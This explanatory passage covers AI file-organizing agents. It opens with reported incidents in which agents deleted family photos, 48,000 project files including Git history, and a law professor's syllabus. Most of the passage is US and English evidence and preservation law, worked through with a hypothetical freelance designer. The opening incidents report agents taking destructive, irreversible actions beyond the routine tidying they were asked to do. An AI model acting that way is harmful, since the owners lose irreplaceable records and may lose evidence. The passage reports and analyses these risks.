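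The photos could be recovered because a copy existed on someone else's servers and Davidov noticed in time. If the agent had deleted a folder that the family opened only once a year, the 30 days could have passed before anyone looked. NDTV ends its account with tens of thousands of files downloading and doesn't report whether their folders and dates were restored too.

The second accident happened during programming work, but the same mistake could occur when an agent reorganizes files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was repairing software for analysing stock-options data. One of its jobs was to rebuild a test environment that contained *junctions*, which are Windows entries that look like folders but point to folders elsewhere.

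An agent deleted about 48,000 of a project's live files because it treated junctions, which are pointers to other folders, as ordinary folders. Deleting a junction removes only the pointer, but the agent followed the junctions and deleted the real files they led to. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code and reports that the deletion took just over 100 seconds, too fast for most people to notice and stop it.

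The project used Git, a program that records every version of a set of files. Git normally keeps this history in a hidden folder inside the project, so a deletion that covers the whole project can delete the history too. The agent damaged the history beyond recovery. Commenters on Reddit criticized the owner for having no remote backup, according to SC Media UK.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude, who warned others about the deletion in November, got the files back through Dropbox.

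In its apology, the agent blamed its "own carelessness" but didn't identify the technical cause. Renumbering files can overwrite some of them, though it's unclear whether that happened here. Suppose a folder contains `week3`, `week4` and `week5`, and an agent on a Mac or Linux computer adds one to each number, starting with the lowest. Renaming `week3` to `week4` overwrites the old `week4`, because the usual command doesn't ask first. The agent then renames that file to `week5`, overwriting the old `week5`, and finally to `week6`. The only file left is `week6`, which contains the notes for week 3. Starting with the highest number avoids the problem.

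Both recoveries relied on cloud storage providers keeping deleted files for a while. Programs that synchronize a folder usually copy deletions too, so the online copy is deleted soon after the local one and can be recovered only while the provider retains it.

### What gets reported

In each of these news stories, the owner lost something valuable, found out quickly and had no doubt about the cause. Two of the owners were also prominent enough for a post to attract reporters. The AI Incident Database's entry on Davidov's photos is based on a single news article, so without that article the incident might not be in the database.

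A misfiled receipt is much less likely to be reported publicly. The owner would first have to look for it, which may not happen until a dispute or an audit years later. They would then have to remember where it used to be and realize that an agent had moved it. Even then, few people would post about one receipt and few journalists would write about it.

Lost dates are nearly as hard to notice. The Obsidian user whose notes all ended up with the same creation date found out because lists of notes by year stopped working. Someone without such lists might not have noticed for years. Even this case was reported only on a user forum.

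The reports also don't include the number of tidy-ups that went well, so they can't show how often a routine request ends in a deletion. Three deletions in thousands of requests would mean a much higher risk to the next owner than three in many millions. The cases are good evidence that a routine request can end in a deletion, and they show some of the ways this happens. They provide almost no evidence about losses that leave every file in place.

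Tests can find those losses because the researchers know the right answer beforehand. DELEGATE-52 tests for damage inside documents, and InfoOrgBench tests for filing errors. In the design tasks, nearly half of the outputs kept every proposal intact but put at least one in the wrong place, which an owner checking only for missing proposals would not have noticed. Those agents couldn't see the old folders, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary tidying. None of these tests has an agent tidy a folder that someone arranged for their own work and then measures how many of the old groupings, names and dates survive. Comparing the files' paths, dates and hashes before and after would be enough to score such a test.

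## Can a reorganized file still serve as evidence in court?

A court in the United States would probably still accept a reorganized file as evidence. Moving or renaming a file rarely keeps it out of a trial, though it can make a judge or jury less likely to believe it. Editing or converting a file is riskier, and an agent's summary is a poor substitute for the document it summarizes.

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in federal courts, and most states have modelled their own rules on them. A dispute over one freelancer's invoice would more likely go to a state small-claims court, where judges tend to be less strict about evidence. Even in federal court, the two sides often agree that most documents are genuine. The rules matter when the two sides disagree, so they are a reasonable guide to how an opponent could use an agent's reorganization to challenge a file.

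Suppose the bakery refuses to pay for the extra work and the travel it involved, and the designer sues.

### Hearsay and the designer's own records

Rule 801, in the text that the U.S. House of Representatives publishes, defines hearsay as a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers to prove that its contents are true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the opposing party can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. An amendment to the rule took effect on 1 December 2026 by order of the U.S. Supreme Court, but it concerns witnesses' own earlier statements and doesn't affect the designer's files.

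The hearsay rule doesn't exclude the signed contract, because the promises in it create the parties' obligations and the designer isn't offering them as a report of something that happened. The client's email is also allowed under this rule, because an opponent's own statement isn't hearsay when it's used against them. That includes a statement by an employee of the bakery about a matter within their job.

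The designer's own records are harder to admit. If the designer offers the mileage log to prove a trip to the bakery, the log is hearsay. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records, and a freelancer can use it because "business" includes an "occupation, or calling". The table shows how an agent's work affects each of the exception's conditions.

| What Rule 803(6) requires | After a move or rename | After an edit | For an agent's summary |
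|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information, at or near the time | Still true of the contents, but not of the new name | Not true of anything the agent changed much later | Not true if the agent wrote it long afterwards |
| The business kept the record in the course of a regular activity | Usually still true | Usually still true of the earlier version | Doubtful for a one-off summary |
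| Making such records was a regular practice | Still true | Still true of the original entries | Doubtful for a one-off summary |
| A qualified witness or a certificate shows all of this | Harder if the witness can't explain the new arrangement | Harder if the witness can't say what changed | Hard, since the witness didn't write it |
| The opponent doesn't show that the source or the method of preparation is untrustworthy | Odd dates or wrong names help the opponent | Unexplained changes help more | Anything the summary omits helps the opponent |

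The timing condition is the hardest one for edits to meet. If the designer tells the agent in December 2026 that a journey in March 2025 was 83 km, not 38, the information comes from someone with knowledge, but 21 months after the journey. The other entries in the log still qualify if the designer can show which ones the agent didn't change, which may be difficult without an earlier copy.

Routine use of an agent meets the conditions about regular practice more easily than a single large reorganization does. An agent that enters each trip on the evening the designer reports it is probably making a business record, much as a bookkeeper would. An overview that the agent writes once, after a dispute has started, looks more like something made for the dispute.

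A new file name chosen by an AI model may not be hearsay, because Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court considered whether a satellite image from Google Earth was hearsay. The program had automatically placed a labelled marker on the image from a set of coordinates. The court ruled that the marker wasn't hearsay because no person had made the assertion, though it would have been if someone had placed and labelled the marker by hand.

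The filename `2025-03-14_receipt_paper.pdf` isn't good evidence of when the designer bought the paper. The designer would have to show that the agent chooses dates accurately, and the receipt itself is better proof. The rules also let a party use a statement that its opponent has adopted, so if the designer emailed the renamed file to the bakery as proof of purchase, the bakery could argue that the designer had vouched for the date.

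### When a court wanted proof that nothing had changed

The case record-keepers worry about is *In re Vinhnee* (2005). American Express was trying to stop a bankrupt customer from escaping a credit card debt, and offered its electronic account statements as business records. Although the customer didn't appear at trial, the judge refused to admit the statements because the company's witness knew too little about the computer system, and American Express lost.

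The judge had given the company a second chance to fix this in writing, and it sent a declaration that named its hardware and software and called them standard and reliable. On appeal, a panel of bankruptcy judges agreed that this wasn't enough. The panel wanted to know who could get into the database, how the company logged changes to it, what backups it kept and how it checked that the records stayed intact. The panel was less worried about how an electronic record was made than about what might have happened to it since.

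The designer would do badly on these questions, because an agent had access to every file in `Studio` and nobody kept a log of what it changed.

But many courts have required less than *Vinhnee* does. In *U-Haul International v. Lumbermens Mutual Casualty* (2009), the federal appeals court for the same region admitted summaries of insurance payments that a company had printed from its database for the lawsuit. It was enough that the payments had been entered at around the time they were made and that a manager who knew the record-keeping system could describe it. The people who entered the payments didn't have to testify. Nobody had shown that the data was altered, so the decision doesn't directly contradict *Vinhnee*, but it makes records much easier to admit in ordinary cases.

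The text of the rule has since changed in the same direction. The 2013 wording in the U.S. Code's *Rule 803* required that nothing about the source or preparation of the record "indicate a lack of trustworthiness", but didn't specify who had to prove it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) adopted an amendment that put this burden on the opponent. To keep the mileage log out on this ground today, the bakery would have to point to something wrong with it. Saying that computer files in general are easy to change probably wouldn't be enough, but a total that disagrees with the hidden list of trips might be.

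### Proving that a file is genuine

The designer also has to *authenticate* each document. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the document is what the designer says it is, even if the judge isn't convinced. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes this as a low standard. The conditions for business records are stricter, because the judge must find that each condition is more likely than not to be met.

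Rule 901 lists several ways to meet the standard. A witness can recognize the document. Its contents, appearance and circumstances can show where it came from. For the output of a computer system, someone can describe the system and show that it "produces an accurate result".

Parties sometimes fail even this test because they don't try to meet it. In *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance* (2007), the owners of a yacht struck by lightning disagreed with their insurer about how much an arbitrator had been allowed to decide. Both sides asked for judgment without a trial and attached emails, but neither offered any proof that the emails were genuine. Judge Paul Grimm denied both requests and wrote about 100 pages on how to get electronic evidence admitted. The methods he suggested include metadata and hashes, which can both help identify a particular file.

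Since a 2010 change to the civil procedure rules, a party at that early stage mostly has to show that it *could* present its documents in admissible form. But Grimm's opinion remains a useful checklist. He also places *Vinhnee* at the strict end of a range, with some courts accepting far less.

Courts usually admit emails with little difficulty. In *United States v. Safavian* (2006), the judge admitted emails based on the addresses, names and subjects discussed in them, and rejected the argument that someone might have altered them. People can alter paper documents too, and courts don't routinely exclude those. According to Furman's report, an appeals court in *United States v. Peterson* (2019) agreed that a defendant couldn't show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message without linking the demonstration to the messages in the case.

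Two cases from 2007 suggest when a court will accept a reorganized file. In both, investigators had pasted online chats into word-processing documents, much as an AI agent does when it merges or converts messages. In *United States v. Gagliardi*, the defendant objected that the government could have edited the text. The appeals court allowed the document because the people on the other side of the conversations testified that the copies were accurate. In *United States v. Jackson*, the court excluded the document because parts of the conversations were missing, there were problems with the times, and the original logs no longer existed.

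Both cases were decided by whether a witness could vouch for the copy and whether anything was visibly wrong with it, not by the copying alone. An agent's owner often has trouble vouching for a copy because they weren't watching when the agent made it. The designer remembers the bakery's email and could vouch for a copy of it, but may not remember the entries in a mileage log well enough to say whether the agent changed one.

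The threshold for authentication could rise in some disputes. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support that claim. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

The committee discussed the problem again on 15 October 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support a claim of fabrication. They include missing or anomalous metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a converted file offered without the original, and gaps in the record of who has held the file. Careless reorganization can produce all four in an authentic file.

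The draft isn't in force, and the committee may decide it isn't needed. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026 had seen a party challenge a photo, video or recording as a deepfake. The survey didn't cover ordinary documents, where challenges may be rarer or harder to recognize.

### What a hash certificate proves

Since 2017, Rule 902 has often allowed a party to authenticate electronic evidence with a written certificate instead of a witness. The party must give the other side reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the material.

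| Rule | What a qualified person certifies | What the certificate leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 902(11), which is older than the other two | The record meets the first three conditions for business records | Whether the source or method was untrustworthy |
| 902(13) | An electronic system that gives accurate results generated the record | Whether the information is in fact reliable |
| 902(14) | Data copied from a device or file matches the source, usually because the hashes match | Everything that happened to the source before the comparison |

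According to the committee's explanation of Rule 902(14), quoted in Law Journal Newsletters (2018), matching hashes make it "highly improbable" that a copy differs from the original. Comparing hashes is therefore a good way to settle whether a technician copied a laptop properly, but "original" here means the file the technician copied from.

Suppose a technician copies the designer's mileage log on 5 March 2027 and certifies that the hashes match. The copy in court is then the same as the file on the laptop that day. But the agent worked on the files on 1 December 2026, so if it changed a total, the certificate covers the changed version. If the hash of a backup made on 30 November 2026 also matched, the designer could show that the file hadn't changed since before the agent started. That hash wouldn't prove what the log contained in November 2025.

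A certificate also doesn't make the contents true or admissible. *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)* points out that the other side can still object to the material as hearsay or irrelevant. A hash doesn't show where the file was stored, either. To use the old folder as evidence that the paper was for the bakery's job, the designer needs a record of the old path or has to testify from memory.

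### Originals, copies and summaries

Rule 1002 requires a party to produce the original of a document to prove what it says, but for electronic information, any printout or other readable output counts as an original if it "accurately reflects the information". Rule 1003 allows an accurate duplicate on the same terms as the original, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the duplicate would be unfair.

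Moving a file doesn't come near these limits, but converting one may. A PDF of the mileage workbook's visible sheet accurately reflects the monthly totals, so it would serve as evidence of them. It doesn't reflect the journeys on the hidden sheet or the formula that adds them up, so the designer can't use it to prove either.

A summary isn't an original or a duplicate, so if the designer still has the bakery's email, the designer can't offer the summary "The client approved the colour change" to prove what the email said. The bakery would object, and the court would look at the email, including the three-hour limit.

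Rule 1006 allows a court to admit a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of admissible records that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. Whoever offers it must make the originals or duplicates available to the other side at a reasonable time and place. A table of 400 journeys by client could qualify, though a summary of one email would not. There is no obvious reason an agent couldn't draft the table, provided somebody checks it and can answer for it. If the agent deletes the journey records after adding them up, the designer can't make them available as the rule requires.

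If every original is gone, Rule 1004 allows other evidence of the contents, as long as the party offering it didn't lose or destroy the originals in bad faith. A designer who let an agent delete some emails as clutter was probably careless rather than dishonest, so the court might admit the agent's summary, which it would have excluded while the emails existed. The designer would still have to show that the summary is accurate, without the emails to check it against. If the designer had a duty to keep the emails, the court might also impose sanctions for losing them.

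The bakery probably still has the message it sent, and the designer can ask for it in the lawsuit. If the bakery has the original, knows that it will be an issue and fails to produce it, Rule 1004 again lets the designer prove its contents another way.

### Would a new rule cover an agent's summary?

The committee has been working on a separate rule for evidence that AI produces. Proposed Rule 707 would require AI output offered without an expert to meet the same reliability tests as an expert's opinion. The committee published a first version in August 2025. Comments were mixed, and most commenters thought the original term "machine-generated" was too broad.

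In May 2026 the committee revised the draft rule to refer to "artificial intelligence", but decided to hear from technical experts before sending it out for comment. The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof in exceptional cases. Its explanatory note suggests that courts consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

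Rule 707 is not in force as of December 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The only evidence rules now out for public comment are 104 and 902, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). A September report from the U.S. Courts (2026) still lists Rule 707 as under consideration, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

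Even if the committee adopted it, the draft probably wouldn't cover a simple summary. It applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and it takes no special expertise to read an email and report that the client approved a colour. The draft would be more likely to apply if an agent analysed the designer's accounts and concluded that the packaging job had lost money, or compared two scans and concluded that one was forged. It wouldn't apply to a receipt that an agent had only moved, since the agent didn't produce the receipt.

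Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, notes that no rule squarely stops an ordinary witness from repeating what ChatGPT concluded, according to an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Bellin would expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, so that courts would exclude them unless an exception applied. The original-document rule already keeps out most summaries of documents while the documents survive, so the change would matter more for an agent's account of what it did, such as "I moved 180 files and changed none of them."

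### The signed contract and the exported email

If the agent only moved `contract_signed.pdf`, the digital signatures still validate, and the designer can testify to having signed it. If the agent re-saved the file and broke the signatures, the designer can still testify to signing it, and can point out that both sides followed the contract, with the designer doing the work and the client paying the earlier invoice. That should be enough to authenticate the file under Rule 901.

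The re-saved copy becomes a problem if the bakery says that its payment period is wrong. A PDF reader can no longer confirm that the text matches what the parties signed, and the file's modified date may be almost two years after the signatures. The bakery could argue that this raises a genuine question about authenticity, which is one of the two reasons for refusing a duplicate. More likely, the court would admit the contract and let both sides argue about it. Unless the bakery or a backup still has the original file, which would have settled the matter in seconds, the designer would then be relying on memory.

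`RE colour change.eml` is also easy to authenticate after a move. The designer received it, it came from the client's usual address, and it discusses a proof the two were working on. The mail servers' dates in its headers could add support, since they don't depend on the file's dates on the laptop.

A court would probably admit a PDF printout of the message too, because the printout accurately reflects the text. But without the attachment, the bakery can reasonably question whether the renamed `lindqvist_packaging_proof.pdf` is the version it approved.

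In both cases, the agent's changes would be more likely to weaken the document as evidence than to make it inadmissible. That can still hurt the owner, because a small claim often depends on which of two people the judge believes, and a file with an unexplained name and a date from last December does little to help the person offering it.

### The English approach

English civil courts focus even more on how much weight a document deserves. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, a court can't exclude evidence just because it is hearsay. The Act lists factors for weighing hearsay, including whether the statement was made around the time of the events and whether it is an "edited account". A court can accept a copy of a document no matter how many copies separate it from the original, even if the original no longer exists. It can also accept a document from a business's records without further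 proof if an officer of the business certifies it.

The designer's files would therefore face fewer obstacles in London than in an American federal court. The same gaps in their history would come up, but as reasons to doubt the files rather than exclude them.

English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Judges developed this presumption, and the 1995 Act allowed them to apply it by repealing an older requirement to prove that the computer was in order. The presumption has a bad reputation because of the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software called Horizon contributed to the wrongful convictions of hundreds of people who ran local branches. They had little chance of finding evidence against a system they couldn't inspect. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in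 criminal cases.

It is unclear how far the presumption would help someone who relies on an agent's work. Presuming that the computer worked establishes that it ran the software as designed, but an AI model that works as designed still makes mistakes, such as putting a receipt in the wrong client's folder or dropping a condition from a contract.

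## When does changing or discarding a file break a legal duty to keep it?

Most people can change or delete their own files whenever they like, but once they can see a lawsuit coming, they must keep some of them. Some work, such as stockbroking and government, also has record-keeping rules that apply all the time, and tax law sets its own retention periods. An agent usually doesn't know about any of these duties, because a receipt or contract doesn't show that its owner is in a dispute.

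### When the duty begins

In US civil cases, the general duty to preserve evidence comes from court decisions. According to the law firm Kilpatrick's guide *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, the duty begins when someone reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which can be long before anyone files a complaint. From then on, that person must not destroy "unique, relevant evidence that might be useful to an adversary", according to a 2003 decision quoted in the guide. Most states impose the same duty, according to K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026).

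Suppose that on 16 November 2026 the designer demands payment for the extra work and threatens to sue the bakery. The designer then has a duty to preserve the files about the packaging job, so telling the agent to "tidy this up" on 1 December is risky. If the designer had no reason to expect a dispute until the bakery refused to pay in January 2027, the designer would not have had this duty when the agent tidied the files.

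People often start preserving documents too late. In *Leidig v. BuzzFeed*, Michael Leidig and a news agency sued BuzzFeed over an article that accused them of selling fake stories. Their lawyers had warned BuzzFeed by letter two days before publication, but Leidig did not tell staff to preserve documents until after he filed the lawsuit, nine months later. The court held that the duty had begun "at the very latest" on the day of publication, according to Jackson Kelly's *The Duty to Preserve Metadata*.

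An organization usually carries out this duty through a *litigation hold*, an instruction to stop altering or discarding material that may matter in the lawsuit. The duty goes beyond sending the instruction. In a 2025 Delaware case summarized by Morris James (2025), it included switching off automatic deletion. Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) describes a similar practice in England, where a hold often involves active steps to keep relevant material from being lost or altered. Because a hold covers alteration as well as deletion, a reorganization that deletes nothing can still breach it.

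A freelancer has no legal department to send a hold notice, so the designer has to remember the dispute when opening the agent, and either leave the bakery's files out of the connected folder or tell the agent not to touch them.

### What a court does about a lost file

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a federal court may do when a party loses electronic information. Grimm (2015), the judge who decided *Lorraine*, points out that the rule doesn't create a duty to preserve anything. It covers only the consequences of breaching the existing one. The court works through five questions:

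1. Should the party have preserved the information because it anticipated a lawsuit or was already in one?
2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Can the parties restore or replace it? If they can, the court stops here.
4. Did the loss harm another party's case? If it did, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm.
5. Did the party intend to deprive its opponent of the information? If it did, the court may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the whole case against that party.

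The committee that wrote the current version of the rule said in a note, reprinted in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, that courts shouldn't expect perfection and should be "sensitive to the party's sophistication". So a freelancer who has never been in a lawsuit would get more leeway than an insurance company. In a case discussed in ACEDS's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic*, a court also held that losing data doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

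The committee gives examples of losses that happen despite reasonable steps, such as a flooded computer room, a failed cloud service or a malicious software attack. An owner who chose to run an agent on the files during a dispute would have a weak argument that the agent's mistake belongs on this list, because the committee also tells courts to consider whether the party knew about a risk and protected against it. Anthropic warns users to back up important files before using Cowork, so a designer who made a backup would be in a much better position than one who ignored the warning.

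### Can anyone replace what was lost?

The third question resolves many cases because copies of electronic files often exist elsewhere. In *Morton v. BCAP GDI 1, Inc.*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, Sherry Morton, the founder of a fitness company, had an IT contractor copy a folder to an external drive and delete the original from the company's shared storage. She then sold the company, and the new management had the contractor restore the folder. The buyer later made a claim against Morton over the missing files, and a month or two after that she smashed the drive with a hammer.

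The court refused sanctions under Rule 37(e) because the buyer hadn't shown that any of the information was beyond recovery. The buyer relied on a comparison of file hashes, but couldn't explain how its consultant had computed hashes for files that were supposedly gone. The court did agree with the buyer that sanctions were justified over the drive itself, which it treated as physical evidence outside Rule 37(e).

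Metadata can be harder to replace than contents. In *Leidig v. BuzzFeed Inc* (Magistrate Judge Gorenstein, 2017), Leidig tried to move files by hand to another hard drive to prepare them for the lawsuit, which deleted the originals and created new versions with new metadata. Jackson Kelly reports that the court held that the duty to preserve covered the metadata too, but found no intent to deprive BuzzFeed of evidence. According to Electronic Discovery Law's *Leidig v. Buzzfeed, Inc*, the court barred the plaintiffs from using a date in a document to prove when it was created.

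This is probably the closest human parallel to an agent that copies files into new folders and deletes the originals. If the designer's agent did this with plain `cp` on Linux, the receipt would have no file date earlier than 1 December 2026. A court could reasonably stop the designer from using dates in the files to show the order of events in March 2025.

The table shows how the third and fourth questions might apply to four changes in `Studio`, assuming the duty had begun and the designer took no precautions.

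| What the agent did | Can anyone replace the loss? | Does it hurt the bakery's case? | Likely result if there was no intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the client's email | Yes, if the bakery kept the message | No | None |
| Moved the receipt and kept no list of old paths | Only from a backup or the agent's session history | Only if the old folder might have helped the bakery | Probably none |
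| Changed a March 2025 journey in the mileage log | Only from a backup or an earlier version | Yes, if the designer is claiming for travel | The jury may hear about the change, or the court may exclude the log |
| Deleted the draft contract and its comments | Perhaps, if the bakery has a copy | Yes, if the comments show what the parties meant by a term | The bakery may present evidence about the loss |

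The receipt's old folder supported the designer's own claim that the paper was for the bakery's job. Rule 37(e) addresses harm to *another* party, so a court would have no reason to punish the designer for losing the folder, though the designer would have weaker evidence.

### Carelessness and intent

The most severe measures now require intent, and even gross negligence is not enough. Before 2015, some federal courts let a jury assume that lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, even if that party had only been negligent. The committee rejected this because people who lose information by accident are as likely to lose helpful evidence as harmful evidence.

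A single "tidy this up" therefore shouldn't lead a court to decide the case against the designer. But a court can infer intent from repeated inaction. Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026) describes Cincinnati, an insurer in litigation since 2012 over cover for opioid lawsuits. Cincinnati never properly suspended the automatic deletion of emails and underwriting records, even after the court ordered it to produce them. On 22 July 2026 the court found that this was a choice, because the company had "every opportunity" to stop the deletions for over ten years. The jury must presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to Cincinnati.

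Cincinnati argued that it had saved the relevant emails in its claims system. The court replied that the employees' full inboxes were gone, so nobody could search them for anything else. A court could give the same answer to an owner whose agent kept only the newest version of each file, or a good summary.

An agent that cleans a folder every week works much like automatic deletion. If the designer left it running after threatening to sue, the first lost file would look like an oversight. A second loss would look much worse if the bakery's lawyer had written to complain after the first and the designer still hadn't switched the agent off.

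### Are there different rules for AI?

Kilpatrick reports that courts apply the ordinary preservation rules to AI prompts and outputs. But *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026), from the law firm McGuireWoods's Subject to Inquiry, notes that courts don't yet appear to have decided what counts as reasonable steps to preserve records when AI is involved. The 2025 and 2026 decisions that these firms discuss are about keeping conversations with AI models, and none involves an agent that altered files under a legal hold.

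The broadest order came in May 2025, when a court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI told the company to preserve all ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to erase. *Is AI Changing Legal Hold?* (2026), published by Venio Systems, which sells software for managing legal holds, reports that the court had narrowed the order by September.

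The New York Times, a plaintiff in the same litigation, lost some of its own logs by mistake. An employee responsible for a hold on records from the newspaper's internal AI tool thought the system kept them for a year, but it kept them for only 90 days. The court imposed no sanctions because the logs weren't relevant to the case.

Courts treat deliberate deletion very differently. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* reports that a lawyer who had denied using AI to write a brief deleted his ChatGPT account after receiving a preservation order. The court inferred that the missing history was unfavourable to him.

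These cases matter for file agents because an agent's record of reorganizing files can itself be evidence. The designer's session history may be the only place that still shows where the receipt used to be. It would also show that the designer typed "tidy this up" and not "delete anything about the extra work", which would help if the bakery alleges intent. K&L Gates warns that some AI tools quickly delete or overwrite such data, even when the user has been told to keep it. Anyone who finds that an agent has reorganized files under a hold should therefore stop the agent and save its history before trying to restore anything.

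### Producing files as the owner kept them

In a federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Rule 34 lets the side handing them over either leave them arranged the way it keeps them "in the usual course of business" or sort and label them to match the other side's requests.

Most courts think this rule applies to electronic files, but some disagree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Partners Insight, LLC v. Gill*. The court explained that producing electronic files as they are kept normally means preserving their format and giving enough information about the context in which people kept and used them. For emails, the date, sender, recipients and subject line usually provide enough context. For other files, the context is mostly the file path.

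*Document Correlation* (Berman, 2025) describes a case that shows why file paths matter. MuniCap sued a former employee, Wilson, for allegedly poaching clients. Wilson produced more than 75,000 pages, and MuniCap complained that it couldn't tell which pages answered which request. The court mostly sided with Wilson, because MuniCap could search the files and sort them by their metadata. It made an exception for some spreadsheets that contained figures for particular clients but didn't necessarily identify them. Wilson had to provide the spreadsheets' file paths and folders, or identify which of MuniCap's written questions they related to.

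The designer's receipt has the same gap as Wilson's spreadsheets. Before the tidy-up, the designer could have met such an order by copying one line, `Studio/Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/scan0042.pdf`. Afterwards, the designer can give only the agent's path, which shows that the file is a receipt from 2025.

Whether files in the new folders count as kept in the usual course of business probably depends on timing. If the designer had worked with the folders for a year before the dispute, they would be the designer's ordinary arrangement. If an agent created them two weeks after the designer threatened to sue, the bakery could object that nobody had kept the files that way for business. The designer could then use the second option and label each document with the request it answers. An agent could do this well, as long as it sorted copies and left the originals where they were.

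### When altering a record is a crime

Under section 1519 of the U.S. Code, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, someone who alters, destroys or falsifies a record can go to prison for up to 20 years. The section covers bankruptcy cases and any matter that a federal department or agency is responsible for, such as a federal tax audit, but not a private argument about an invoice.

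According to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly altered or destroyed the record. They must also prove, to the same standard, that the defendant intended to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation that was under way or that the defendant had in mind.

The intent requirement keeps ordinary tidying legal. The list of forbidden acts is so broad that it could cover renaming a receipt, and the law can apply before an investigation starts. Without the requirement, people could commit a crime by letting an agent reorganize files that a federal agency later asked for.

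If an agent misreads a faded date and puts the wrong year in a receipt's filename, the designer hasn't committed this offence, even if an auditor later relies on the name. If the designer expects an audit and tells the agent to put false dates on the receipts, the files might look the same, but the designer intended to mislead the auditor. Using software to make the change is unlikely to be a defence. An honest mistake could also become a problem if the designer later notices the wrong date and hands over the file uncorrected to mislead the auditor.

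### Rules that require an unalterable copy or an audit trail

US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, have a stricter duty that doesn't depend on a dispute. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require them to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Under the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*, they can still do this, or they can use a system that lets them recreate the original if someone modifies or deletes it.

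This second option requires a complete, time-stamped audit trail. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) quotes the trail's main contents, including every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action, and the individuals responsible. If an agent edits records through an employee's account, a log that names only the employee may mislead readers about who chose the change.

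The rule doesn't apply to the designer, but it shows that regulators can permit changes to important records without giving up the originals. With unalterable storage, an agent correcting a broker's client list would have to save the corrected list as a new record. With an audit trail, it could change the list itself, as long as the firm could recover the old version. A summary such as "updated 40 records" wouldn't meet either standard.

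### When an AI log is a government record

US federal agencies can destroy their records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. On 21 August, the Archives' acting chief records officer, William Fischer (2026), sent agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under this guidance, using an AI tool doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether AI material is a record depends on how the agency then uses it, for example whether staff share it, rely on it for a decision or put it into an agency system.

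- A prompt is probably a record if an employee saves it in an agency system and either circulates it or uses it for official purposes beyond personal convenience.
- A meeting summary is probably a record if staff circulate it or treat it as the official account of the meeting.
- An audit trail becomes a record if the agency captures it and uses it for official business, such as an investigation into an employee. A log that an employee keeps only as a reminder is probably a personal file.

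Agencies need to keep some AI records only for a short time. An agency may destroy a *transitory* record when it no longer needs it, provided that it needs the record for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation. It may destroy an *intermediary* record, which someone uses to create a later record, once the later record exists. For example, if an employee uses an AI model's rough transcript to write the official minutes, the transcript may be an intermediary record.

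This rule doesn't apply to every document that an agent summarizes. Emails used for a summary were already records of the agency's business and have their own retention schedule. The guidance also doesn't cover duties in lawsuits, so it doesn't permit an agency to destroy an intermediary record that is under a legal hold.

The guidance lists research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts and revisions as common uses, but it doesn't discuss agents that move or rename existing records. Under the guidance's general test, the log of such a reorganization might not be a federal record until somebody used it, even though it could be the only evidence of where thousands of records used to be. An agency can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand that it needs the log and saving it with the files.

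Australia uses a broader definition of a record but often reaches similar results. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats all AI content that a government agency creates or receives as an official record, but lets agencies destroy much of the less important material as a "normal administrative practice".

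| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
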